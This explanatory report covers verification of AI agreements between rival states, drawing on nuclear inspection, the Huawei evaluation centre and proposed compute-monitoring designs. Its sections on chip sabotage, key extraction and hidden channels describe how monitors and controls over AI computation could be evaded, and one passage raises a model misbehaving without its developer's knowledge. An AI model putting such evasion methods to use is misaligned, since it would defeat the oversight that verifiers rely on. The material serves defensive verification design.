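Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, tried to make the laboratory's job easier by building an information barrier based on an Apple IIe home computer. Its 6502 processor has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip, and enthusiasts have photographed it and reconstructed its entire circuit. Its designers in the 1970s could not have planned a back door for a warhead inspection 40 years later, and the chip has little capacity to run a hidden program.

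The device checks an object against a template. It records 262,144 gamma rays from the object, sorts them by energy into 12 bins and compares the count in each bin, *M*, with the template's count, *T*. It then adds up (*M* − *T*)²/*T* over all 12 bins, and the object passes if the total is below an agreed limit. In tests with ordinary laboratory sources, the old computer recorded essentially the same spectrum as a modern detector system, and it could pick out subtle differences in two to three minutes.

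The age of the design rules out a back door in the original design, but a state that can make exact counterfeits of equipment could still make a chip that looks like a 6502 and does something else. Inspectors would therefore still need random selection. The prototype also needs two new circuit cards, one with a commercial power module. Kütt and Glaser have published the circuit diagrams and suggest replacing the module with separate parts that an inspector could check.

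### Why none of these became routine

Kütt and Glaser write that almost thirty years of research had produced no system that a host would allow near a classified object and that an inspector would also trust. They blame distrust of the electronics. Shea's history suggests a political cause instead, since the Trilateral Initiative ended when new governments lost interest.

Both explanations are probably right, but the political one seems to matter more. No treaty has required states to measure warheads with an information barrier, so no government has had to decide whether an imperfect one was good enough. When the 1987 missile treaty did require a radiation measurement, experts developed a detector that could tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by their neutron emissions, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz,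 2026). That was a much easier task than proving that a sealed object was a real warhead. AI negotiators could likewise start by asking what is the least they need to measure.

### Approval by everyone: Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, in force from 2002, let its members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory. It is a useful contrast because the aircraft were not secret, so experts from any member could examine them and watch their sensors at work. Members protected what was on the ground by limiting what the cameras could record. According to a US official in UNIAN's *U.S. to review compliance of Russia's new digital sensor with Open Skies*, all members had to approve a new sensor before it could be used on treaty flights, and their approval then held over every member's territory.

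Russia's move from film to digital cameras tested this system. The director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Vincent Stewart, told Congress that digital techniques would give Russia a significant advantage in studying American bases, ports and infrastructure. Brookings' *The Case for Open Skies* found his alarm surprising. Members had discussed the change for a decade, American officials helped to certify every new sensor, and the United States was developing digital sensors of its own. The War Zone's *U.S. Refuses To Allow New Russian Planes To Fly Open Skies Flights* pointed out that the treaty did not ban any type of sensor. But Stewart's worry had some basis, because a digital camera can meet the agreed limit and still produce images that are easier to process and combine than film images.

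In September 2018, 72 experts spent ten days outside Moscow examining the Tu-214, a new Russian aircraft for Open Skies Treaty flights. Twenty-two treaty members approved it. The head of the American delegation refused to sign and gave no reason, according to a Russian official cited in The Moscow Times' *U.S. Denies Russian Plane Permission for Reconnaissance Flights, Official Says* (2018). *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018) reported that the United States reversed its decision within days. It signed on 24 September, the last participating state to do so, according to Russian Aviation's *US certifies Russian Tu-214 aircraft for Open Skies Treaty flights* (2018).

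Although the technical process worked, one government could still delay the result without giving a reason. Two rivals running a centre together will each have a veto over equipment anyway, so they would do well to copy the 1990 protocol's deadline and its short list of permitted objections.

### Meters, cameras and splitters

Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, while nobody can yet measure an AI model's potential for harm in that way. Some devices inspectors might put in an AI data centre do measure physical quantities, though, and the nuclear methods should suit them fairly well.

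*Power meters* are the best candidates. They are cheap, so inspectors could dismantle many of them, and simple, so an alteration would be hard to hide. Either side can test one by connecting a heater of known power, which is much easier than borrowing plutonium. Each side could also put its own meter on the same cable and compare readings. The inspected party's main concern would be that the readings are too detailed, because rapid changes in power can reveal how a computation is organised. A circuit that passes on only the average for each minute or hour would act as a simple information barrier. Inspectors might also be able to use the operator's own meters, with a device like the one at Springfields to copy the data.

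*Cameras* already let the IAEA watch nuclear material between inspections. A camera that signs its images could show whether anyone opened a rack or carried out a server. The inspected party would want to fix the camera's position and mask screens and labels, and might insist on a resolution too low to read them. But a modern camera contains a processor and a lot of software, so dismantling a few copies gives less assurance than it does for a meter. Older electronics might be worth the trouble where low-resolution images at a low frame rate are enough.

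*Optical splitters* send a fixed share of the light in a fibre-optic cable to a second cable, which then carries a copy of the data. The simplest kind is a piece of glass with no power supply or software. Inspectors can check these splitters by measuring the light that goes in and comes out, and by cutting a few open. They also need to make sure that no traffic bypasses them. Brotz treats this as a question about the whole system, which no test of a single device can answer.

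A splitter is easy to certify, but it copies everything on the cable, including the inspected party's secrets. The recorder at the other end must protect those secrets by releasing only agreed facts about the data. A 6502 processor is far too slow to handle that much data, so the recorder needs modern chips. With these chips, any laboratory might miss an alteration, and random selection offers the least protection.

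## Checking software and computing hardware that a rival supplied

The closest precedent for checking modern chips and software from a rival is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, opened it in November 2010 under an arrangement with the British government. The centre's staff look for weaknesses in the equipment that Huawei sells to British phone and broadband networks.

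### Huawei's laboratory in Banbury

Huawei owned the centre and paid for it, but Britain decided who worked there and what they examined. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*. All of them needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. Recruits worked under escort for about six months while officials vetted them, and those who failed had to leave. Few people had both the skills for the work and a background that would pass vetting.

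Both sides had to approve the building. British security teams judged it secure enough for the work, and Huawei's headquarters accredited it to hold all of the company's source code.

From 2014 a board oversaw the centre. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired it, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy. Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could act independently of Huawei's headquarters. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) summarises the firm's audit for 2020, which was largely favourable. But the letter that gave the centre's managing director control over money and staff had lapsed that December, and Huawei had met six of nine requests for hardware late. The board concluded that the late deliveries had done no harm. Still, an owner could seriously obstruct an inspection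 by letting such letters expire and delivering hardware late, even if it never refused a request.

The centre was good at finding flaws. In 2018 it evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. Many were basic, such as default passwords. In 2019 it found a vulnerability "of national significance", which Huawei fixed before anyone exploited it, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*.

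The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering rather than to the Chinese state. That is probably right, but poor engineering also makes sabotage easier to hide, because a deliberate back door can look just like a careless mistake and would be easy to miss among several hundred others.

### Matching the code to the product

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a build process turns it into a binary, the file that a machine runs. The Banbury staff read Huawei's source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. If Huawei had built them from different code, the review would have revealed little about the equipment in use. The staff therefore tried to rebuild each binary from the source code and explain any differences from Huawei's version.

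For years they couldn't do this at any useful scale. Huawei's build machines contained leftover code from earlier builds, and some of its tools could produce different output from the same input. By early 2018 the centre had a repeatable build for only one product, and British operators couldn't install that version because it depended on software their networks lacked. The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in 2019 that it could give only "limited assurance" about the equipment already in use.

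Huawei did better in 2020, ten years after the centre opened, when it supplied eight product builds that met the test. It also promised that every official release of its network products sold in Britain from that December would meet it. The HCSEC Oversight Board still found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software that year. A match proves only that the product was built from the reviewed code, which may still be bad.

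Rival states could avoid much of this delay by accepting software for a joint centre only if both can rebuild it. Each side would compile the same source code on its own machines and compare fingerprints of the results. If the fingerprints matched, neither side's build machine could have added anything that the other's did not. The two sides should do this before the agreement takes effect, because a supplier has less reason to fix its build process once its product is in use.

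American sanctions caused a different problem. In 2019 the United States put Huawei's British company, including the centre, on a trade blacklist, and in November 2020 the centre moved to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, so that it could keep working. Further American rules cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The UK government said in its *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* that Huawei was now making chips with "unknown and untested tools", which made adequate assurance harder and "potentially impossible". A joint AI centre could face the same problem if sanctions or shortages forced one side to change suppliers, so its founding agreement should require new checks after any such change.

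The direction went to 35 operators in October 2022 and requires them to remove Huawei from their public 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). The centre still has a legal role because Huawei equipment that may stay generally needs an evaluation under the centre's arrangements, unless ministers decide that these no longer work. The centre's company was active in 2026 and had filed accounts up to the end of 2024, according to CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*.

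Britain could at least choose another supplier. In August 2026 its government sought powers to ban risky suppliers from other critical sectors, including data centres (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). States that want to check each other's AI don't have that option, because they have to examine whatever their rival is running.

### Why advanced chips resist inspection

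Two parties can compare software files bit by bit, but they have no equivalent test for chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion transistors (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), about 19 million times as many as the 1970s processor in the Apple IIe warhead detector.

To see a chip's circuits, engineers strip it down one layer at a time and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. An H100 chip covers about eight square centimetres and has more than a dozen layers. At ten nanometres per pixel, an image of one layer would contain eight trillion pixels, and a microscope recording ten million pixels a second would take more than nine days to capture it. The process destroys the chip, so inspectors must assume that the one they plan to use is identical to the one they examined.

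They also need the chip's design to compare the pictures with, but the full design of a leading chip is one of its maker's most valuable secrets. Nvidia would be unlikely to want to give it to Chinese inspectors, and the US government would probably forbid it.

Even perfect pictures of a chip might not reveal sabotage. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that control how each transistor conducts. This adds no parts and leaves the layout unchanged, so it is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope, according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found no single technique sufficient against a highly capable attacker. Such an attacker could also hide a flaw in a circuit design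 that the chipmaker bought from another firm, or swap the piece of silicon inside the package. A software update can't repair any of these kinds of sabotage.

### Confidential computing when the owner is a state

Confidential computing avoids inspection but requires both sides to trust the chip's manufacturer. The chip encrypts the data it is working on and signs its results with a secret key that only it should hold. Anyone who extracts the key can sign false statements.

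In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They put a device between a server's memory module and its socket and recorded the encrypted traffic. The encryption always produced the same output for the same data at the same address, and these repetitions revealed enough for the researchers to recover signing keys from Intel and AMD systems. With the keys, they could make it seem that an AI job was running under Nvidia's protection when it wasn't. The equipment cost less than $1,000. Battering RAM, another attack published that autumn, used a device costing about $50. Intel and AMD say their protections are not meant to stop someone with physical access to the memory.

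That exclusion makes sense for a cloud company, which would lose its customers if it attacked them. But a state that owns a data centre has full physical access to it, and far more money and time than a university team. It could forge a statement that an approved model produced a given answer, or read a rival's secret test questions.

In a joint centre, guards from both sides could stop anyone from attaching such a device, but they could not protect against a manufacturer that had secretly given keys to its own government. Confidential computing would still help, because an attacker would have to get past both the chip's protections and the guards.

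### A design with no shared trust in chips

*A system overview* is a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Oxford Hardware AI Governance Lab. Cankaya recommends that each rival rely only on processors from its own suppliers, instead of seeking processors that both can trust. The two sides would jointly inspect only simple parts, such as optical fibres and splitters, that have no logic in which to hide anything.

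The checks take place in a closed room inside the inspected party's data centre, with no connection to outside networks. The room contains at least three small computer clusters. The inspected party, the inspecting party and a third party each trust a different one. The clusters should have different suppliers and share as little software as possible, so that one flaw can't compromise them all. The equipment might fit into three server racks.

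Passive splitters copy all incoming data to every cluster, so each works from the same evidence. The inspecting party chooses which records to check and sends its choice through a one-way link, which has a laser only at the sending end and a detector only at the receiving end. The inspected party can attach splitters to the link to check that no light travels backwards.

Nothing leaves the room until the clusters' outputs agree. Even then, an answer could carry a hidden message in its timing or in tiny variations of the light. Before the answer leaves, the inspected party therefore passes it through a device that converts the light into an electrical signal and then back into new light, sent at a different time. Because this device might change the answer, another splitter sends a copy of the new signal back to the inspecting party's computer, which checks that the answer is the same.

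The network taps that record the data centre's traffic follow the same principle. The inspecting party relies on them to fingerprint the traffic correctly, and the inspected party fears they will leak it. A splitter gives the inspected party a copy of every fingerprint a tap sends, and the inspected party recomputes each one from its own records.

The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose must also prevent the inspected party from hiding messages in the headers of network packets. Some header fields need unpredictable numbers for security, so the device can't fill them with zeros. Instead, the two sides generate the numbers with a coin-flip protocol. In the usual version, each side commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers and a formula combines them. The result is random as long as one side was honest. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about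 as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

Rerunning AI work in reasonable time takes a fast, complex chip, which neither side can fully inspect. Cankaya proposes dividing the job between a small trusted device, the "instructor", and a fast untrusted one, the "executor". The instructor sends the executor the inputs of a computation but not the answer that the inspected party recorded, because a sabotaged executor could simply repeat that answer. The executor therefore has to do the computation, and the instructor compares the result with the record.

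This works only if the inputs don't reveal the answer. A cheat could hide the answer in the log that accompanies a record, in a form that only the sabotaged chip can read. The instructor should therefore pass on as few details as possible, in a fixed format.

The room is the weakest part of the design. The inspecting party's cluster has to read the inspected party's data, possibly including the model's weights, so the only protection is to keep anything unapproved from leaving the room. Cankaya thinks even a few leaked bits could matter. A malicious cluster could leak a bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, so the two sides would have to limit how many wrong answers they accept. Nobody has built the complete system, and the draft leaves basic questions open, such as how to bring electric power into the room securely.

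### One disputed record

Suppose State A declares that its approved model answered a customer's question on 3 March. State B suspects that a more powerful, undeclared model wrote the answer.

1. On 3 March the question and the answer pass through a network tap. The tap can't tell where a record begins or ends. It fingerprints the traffic in blocks, and both states store the fingerprints. A keeps the traffic itself, with a list of which blocks belong to which record.
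2. In June, B challenges the blocks that A has listed for this record.
3. A brings the original traffic, the approved model and a technical log into the closed room. Splitters copy them to all three clusters.
4. Each cluster fingerprints the traffic and compares the result with the fingerprints from March. If A can't produce the traffic, or the fingerprints differ, A has failed the challenge. In this case they match, so A has not altered the record since March.
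5. In each cluster, the instructor sends the question, the model and the necessary log entries to the executor and holds back the recorded answer. The executor computes an answer, which turns out to differ from the record.
6. The clusters compare their verdicts. All three found the same mismatch, so the fingerprints of the disputed blocks leave the room, and both states receive them. If the clusters had disagreed, nothing would have left, and the two sides would have had to investigate the clusters.

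B now knows that the declared model and log do not reproduce the answer, but it has not seen the question, the answer or the weights. It also doesn't know whether A cheated, because a faulty machine or a mistake in the log could have caused the same mismatch. The draft leaves the two governments to agree on how to find the cause.

### Can anyone repeat an AI computation exactly?

Step 5 depends on an honest rerun giving exactly the same answer. This is hard to achieve because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. An AI model adds billions of numbers for every word it produces, and a tiny difference can occasionally make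 it choose a different word, after which the rest of the text may also differ.

According to Cankaya, the order of addition depends on five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the work is divided among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips process together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes a single number per step. With this information, a different kind of machine can imitate the original order. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model. However, leading models are far larger, and the demonstration software was not built for speed.

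A reader of the draft objected that exact replay requires every part of the system, from the mathematical libraries to the data pipeline, to behave predictably, and that any update could break the replay. The reader argued that redesigning everything would slow down both honest and dishonest work, and that developers would move their work to unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that repeatable results are already normal when a finished model answers questions, and that the developer DeepSeek makes its models repeatable for its own reasons. The reader accepted this for finished models.

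Training is harder to check because each step changes the model and depends on all the steps before it. The reader therefore doubted that inspectors could check a few steps at random without much effort. Cankaya suggests starting with finished models and auditing new models after training until better methods exist. That would suit a joint evaluation centre but not be enough for a treaty that limits training.

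The same reader pointed out that much of the software belongs to companies that keep their code secret. Cankaya answered that inspectors need only the order of addition, which reveals very little about a product. This was true of cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed-source math library. That result is encouraging, but it covers only one library, and a chipmaker with a less regular design might have more to hide.

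Cost is the least certain point. Cankaya wants the monitoring equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Taps on a data centre's outside connections might achieve this because they handle relatively little traffic. Taps on the links between chips would handle far more. A data centre that trained a model jointly with another would also need very fast outside connections, and Cankaya would monitor only a random selection of those connections.

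Another reader raised the problem of hidden data centres, which Cankaya treats as separate and largely political. A third reader asked about a model that misbehaves without its developer's knowledge. Its traffic would match every fingerprint, and the fear of getting caught, which is supposed to deter governments, might not deter the model.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a result without revealing the data behind it, could eventually replace the closed room. But they are slow. In a demonstration that the draft cites, a powerful chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (word fragments). They also work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet made them reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding. Cankaya treats them as a second plan for when they mature.

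### FlexHEG: building the checks into the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put a second processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure meant to resist tampering. This "guarantee processor" would monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had done. It could also block a computation that broke agreed rules, whereas Cankaya's system can only detect a violation afterwards.

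The guarantee processor is itself a chip, so rivals would need a way to trust it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers adapting an existing design, developing a new one together, or using two processors, one from each bloc. With two processors, the device could lock itself whenever they disagreed. This is similar to Cankaya's comparison of outputs, except that a disagreement would stop real work, so a bloc that could make its own processor fail on command could shut down its rival's AI.

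The enclosure is even harder to verify, because engineers can prove mathematical facts about a program but not about a metal case. The blocs could put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the chips its rival uses, which would give it a good reason to make them strong.

Aarne and Petrie also propose that inspectors from each bloc watch the factories and examine one in every thousand finished devices, taking detailed images of at least some of them. If a cheat had altered 1,000 devices, there would be a 63 per cent chance that the sample included at least one. But a cheat who wants to steal a model may need only one altered device, and the chance of sampling it is 0.1 per cent. Aarne and Petrie therefore add other precautions, such as assigning devices to customers at random, so that a cheat can't choose where an altered one goes.

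FlexHEG is also much further from use. Ansari says this kind of on-chip monitoring needs more research and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four years for wide deployment. Cankaya's design is meant to work with existing hardware and take weeks or months to install, but nobody has built it yet. Ansari also warns that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure.

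A joint evaluation centre is small and needs guards anyway, so it can use Cankaya's closed room without waiting for new chips. FlexHEG would be more useful in the many data centres where neither side could keep guards permanently. An agreement based on FlexHEG would also have to cover the ordinary AI chips already in use, because a state could use those to run whatever the new chips blocked.

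## Keeping custody of equipment, models and tests

After inspectors check a machine, they still need to know that nobody tampers with it. They rely on a chain of custody, which is an unbroken record of who held an item, with proof that nobody altered it. The IAEA calls an intact chain "continuity of knowledge". In Iran, the agency lost that continuity first for centrifuges and then for uranium, and part of the loss is permanent.

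### Seals, cameras and doors

A seal works only because inspectors will later find the damage if someone breaks it. It can't keep anyone out, since a person with pliers can cut one in seconds. The IAEA's guide for governments and plant operators (2014) describes several types. The most common is a metal seal, which inspectors fit to containers of nuclear material and to cabinets that hold their own equipment. Inspectors can check a fibre-optic seal on the spot, using a reader that compares it with a stored image. An electronic seal suits a door in regular use because staff can open and close the seal many times and it records each occasion.

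A seal can show that someone opened a container but not what they did inside, so the IAEA adds cameras. Like seals, cameras don't delay anyone, and they record only what is in front of them. At one plant, workers brought in a toolbox that blocked part of the camera's view and was big enough to hold the nuclear items in the room, so inspectors had to establish the inventory again. Fork-lift trucks and plastic sheeting around building work have caused similar problems. The problem is harder at an AI centre, because a drive that holds a whole model fits in a pocket.

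Tamper-indicating housings around sensors and cables slow an attacker slightly and show the damage, unless the attacker can replace them with good copies.

Inventories detect missing, extra or swapped items, but only on the day of the count, so a theft could go unnoticed for as long as the interval between counts. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

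Under two-person entry, a door opens only with two people's keys, and in a joint centre each state would hold one. This stops a lone insider, and it delays a hostile government until it has bribed or tricked one of the other side's guards. Doors and guards might delay the host's army by a few minutes, which could be long enough to wipe the machines if the founding agreement allows it.

All these measures also produce false alarms. According to the IAEA's guide, seal failure is a common cause of anomalies, and plant staff sometimes have to break a seal in an emergency, such as a water leak. Components of the IAEA's unattended monitors typically run for more than 150 months between failures, but the agency still duplicates the sensors and adds backup batteries. A centre with 100 components that each failed once in 150 months would have about eight failures a year, and each might look like tampering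 at first.

### How the IAEA lost track in Iran

Under the nuclear deal that Iran and six world powers reached in 2015, the IAEA could monitor the workshops where Iran made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran began dropping its commitments a year later and stopped carrying them out altogether on 23 February 2021.

Two days before that deadline, the IAEA and Iran agreed on a stopgap. The cameras would keep running for up to three months, but Iran would hold the recordings. If Washington lifted its sanctions, Iran would hand them over. Otherwise, Iran's atomic energy organisation said, the footage would "be deleted forever" (USIP, *Iran, Nuclear Watchdog Reach Deal on Monitoring*). The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the arrangement avoided "flying completely blind" (World Nuclear News, *IAEA, Iran extend technical understanding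 until 24 June*). He hoped inspectors could later use the recordings to reconstruct what had happened.

The two sides extended the stopgap by a month and then let it lapse on 24 June. Inspectors still had to visit at least every three months to replace the cameras' memory cards and batteries, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2021). The service date of 24 August passed without a visit.

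By then Iran had taken down four of the cameras, after an apparent act of sabotage on 23 June damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj. Iran blamed Israel for the sabotage and did not let inspectors examine the cameras until 4 September. Bloomberg (2021) reported that one was destroyed, one was badly damaged and two looked intact. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. Iran said the sabotage had destroyed the records, while Grossi called the disappearance "very strange", according to Arms Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. Either account could be true, and the IAEA had no second copy of the recordings to check.

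On 12 September Iran agreed that inspectors could service the equipment and replace the storage media, and that the used media would stay in Iran under seals from both sides. Inspectors did this from 20 to 22 September everywhere except Karaj, where Iran turned them away on 26 September, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). In December the two sides agreed that the agency would reinstall cameras at Karaj. Iranian security and judicial officials would first examine a sample camera with inspectors present (IAEA, 2021), which suggests that Iran suspected the cameras themselves.

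In June 2022 Iran removed all the monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 deal. The agency lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, some of their main parts, heavy water and uranium concentrate. That continuity cannot be restored, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

Ordinary inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty continued, so in early June 2025 the IAEA still knew of more than 20,000 centrifuges in Iran's three declared enrichment plants. But it could not tell how many more Iran had made since 2021 and put elsewhere. On 12 June Iran announced a fourth plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its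 inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

At the start of the bombing, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent. Grossi told the Associated Press that this stock could be enough for up to ten bombs. Iran's foreign minister wrote on 13 June that the country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials, so some of the uranium may have moved.

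According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on how to resume inspections. Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board demanded information about Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. By February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked for access but did not get it. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. In June the IAEA reported that it could give no information about the size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium.

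The IAEA's board voted on 9 September to report Iran to the UN Security Council, its first referral of Iran in 20 years, according to Arete News' *Iran nuclear dispute returns to Security Council on verification gap* (2026). In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president threatened its nuclear sites. The IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Since the first attacks, IAEA inspectors had worked only at the Bushehr power station. They had not checked the highly enriched uranium for 17 months.

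### Evidence that one side can withhold

Iran could keep footage from the IAEA without forging any, by holding on to the memory cards, postponing a service visit or reporting that a recorder had vanished. The two seals on the stored media would have shown whether someone had opened it, but they could not make Iran hand it over. Iran could also bargain with the footage, and the more the IAEA needed it, the more Iran could hope to get in return.

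Iran had reasons for keeping the footage at home. Pictures of a workshop could help someone planning to bomb it, and attackers hit Iranian workshops in 2021 and 2025. In November 2026 Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. A state that fears such attacks will probably refuse to send live pictures abroad, so a workable arrangement has to store evidence outside the inspected party's control without letting anyone else read it.

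The IAEA can also repair one of its two losses more fully than the other. If Iran lets inspectors back in, they can weigh and sample whatever uranium they find, but they can't go back and film the centrifuge production of 2022. A gap in custody of an AI model creates both kinds of loss. The two sides can recompute the model's fingerprint afterward to show that the file is unchanged, but no later test can show that nobody copied it during the gap.

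### Split keys and double encryption

If a large file is encrypted, the two sides can guard a short key instead of the whole file, and they can split that key between them. Suppose the key *K* is a string of ones and zeros. A trusted machine generates a random string *A* of the same length and computes *B* = *K* ⊕ *A*, where ⊕ compares two strings digit by digit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If *K* is 1011 and *A* is 0110, then *B* is 1101. One side takes *A* and the other takes *B*. Neither string alone reveals anything about the key, but together they recover it, because *A* ⊕ *B* = *K*.

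If a share is lost or withheld, the file can never be read, so this method would not have helped the IAEA much. Iran could have kept its half of the key. For evidence, it is better to make three shares, any two of which can recover the key. The machine treats the key as a number *K*, picks a random number *a*, and hands out *K* + *a*, *K* + 2*a* and *K* + 3*a*. It does the arithmetic modulo a large prime so that one share alone reveals nothing about the key. Twice the first share minus the second is *K*, and the other pairs work similarly. Each rival could hold one share and a neutral state the third, while all three keep a copy of the encrypted recordings. The inspected party could then neither delete the evidence nor block its release alone, but it would have to trust the neutral state not to secretly help its rival decrypt the recordings.

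That risk may be acceptable for pictures of a corridor but not for a model's weights. A leak of the weights would do a lot of harm, while losing the centre's copy would do little because the owner always has another at home. The owner alone should therefore hold the key to the weights until the test begins.

Double encryption suits the output of a test, such as transcripts that contain one side's questions and the other side's answers. Each side loads its own key into the test machine, which encrypts the output with State A's key and then encrypts the result with State B's. Either state can store the file, but neither can read it alone. Whoever removes the last layer of encryption reads the contents first and could lie about them, so the two sides should open the file on a machine they both watch. The test machine should also record a fingerprint of the output before encrypting it, so that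 neither side can later present a different version.

Encryption protects a model's weights in storage and in transit. Once a machine decrypts the model to run it, the weights are in its memory in readable form. Their safety then depends on whether both sides certified the machine properly and have guarded it since.

### Wiping a machine and proving it

After a test, State A wants proof that no machine at the centre still holds its model. A delete command usually just marks the space as free. A stronger method fills the machine's entire storage with random data and then checks that the data are there. Random data can't be compressed, so a machine with eight terabytes of storage that holds eight terabytes of random data has no room for anything else.

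1. The custodians disconnect the machine, so that it can't fetch answers from another device.
2. Each side supplies a stream of random data. The machine combines the two streams with ⊕ and writes the result over all its storage. As in the coin-flip protocol, one honest side is enough to make the result unpredictable.
3. Each side names blocks at random, and the machine has to return their contents within a short time limit.

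As with sampled records, a machine that has kept a fraction *f* of its storage for something else passes *n* challenges with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of hiding a one-terabyte model in eight terabytes of storage through 100 challenges is less than two in a million. But one hidden gigabyte, which could hold a very large set of test questions, would escape 100 challenges about 99 times in 100, and catching it with 95 per cent probability would take about 24,000 challenges. Alternatively, each side can send a fresh random number and demand a fingerprint of that number together with the entire storage, which the machine can't compute if even one block is missing.

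The method depends on everyone knowing how much storage the machine has. Solid-state drives contain unreported spare memory to replace worn-out parts, and a saboteur could have added more. Drives are cheap enough to shred after every test, but AI chips are too expensive, so the centre has to rely on wiping their memory, cutting the power and having certified the hardware beforehand.

### One model, from delivery to deletion

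Suppose State A sends a one-terabyte model on a drive to a centre it runs with State B. Before shipping the drive, A encrypts the model and lodges two fingerprints with both governments, one of the encrypted file and one that commits A to the model itself. The centre's reader handles a gigabyte a second, so it needs about 17 minutes to read the file. The custody log might look like this:

| Time | Handover or check | Witnesses | Sign of failure |
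|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:00 | A's courier delivers the drive in a sealed case | One custodian from each state | The seal differs from the image A sent ahead |
| Mon 09:20 | An offline reader fingerprints the encrypted file | Both custodians | The result differs from the fingerprint A lodged |
| Mon 10:00 | The custodians lock the drive in the vault | Both custodians, on camera | A broken seal, a gap in the video or an entry with only one key |
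| Tue 08:00 | The custodians carry the drive to the test machine | Both custodians | The serial number is not the one in the log |
| Tue 08:30 | A second courier from A enters the key, and the machine decrypts the model | A's courier and B's custodian, who can't see the keypad | The model does not match A's commitment |
| Tue 10:00 | The tests begin and run until Thursday evening | Two people from each state, in shifts | An open casing, an unexplained restart or a new cable |
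| Thu 18:00 | The double-encrypted output leaves on a new drive | Both custodians | The file is larger than the agreed size |
| Thu 19:00 | The custodians wipe the machine's storage and memory | One technician from each state, with separate challenges | A wrong or late answer |
| Fri 09:00 | The custodians shred the delivery drive and the machine's drives | Both custodians and A's courier | A drive is missing from the inventory |
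| Fri 12:00 | Both teams close the log | The two team leaders | The two copies of the log differ |

Losing custody of the drive is less serious than losing custody of the machine while it holds the readable model. Anyone who steals the drive on Monday gets a file they can't read, and A can send another. The machine holds the model in readable form for about 60 hours, from Tuesday at 08:30 until the wipe, and someone could copy it in 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second. A centre with too few guards should put them in the test room and rely on seals and cameras for the vault.

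The log needs protection too. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the entry before it, so that nobody can change Monday's record without changing every later one. Both sides sign each entry, and each sends a copy of the log to its own capital every evening. If someone seizes the building or one side stops cooperating, each side still has the record up to the previous evening.

### Choosing the algorithms

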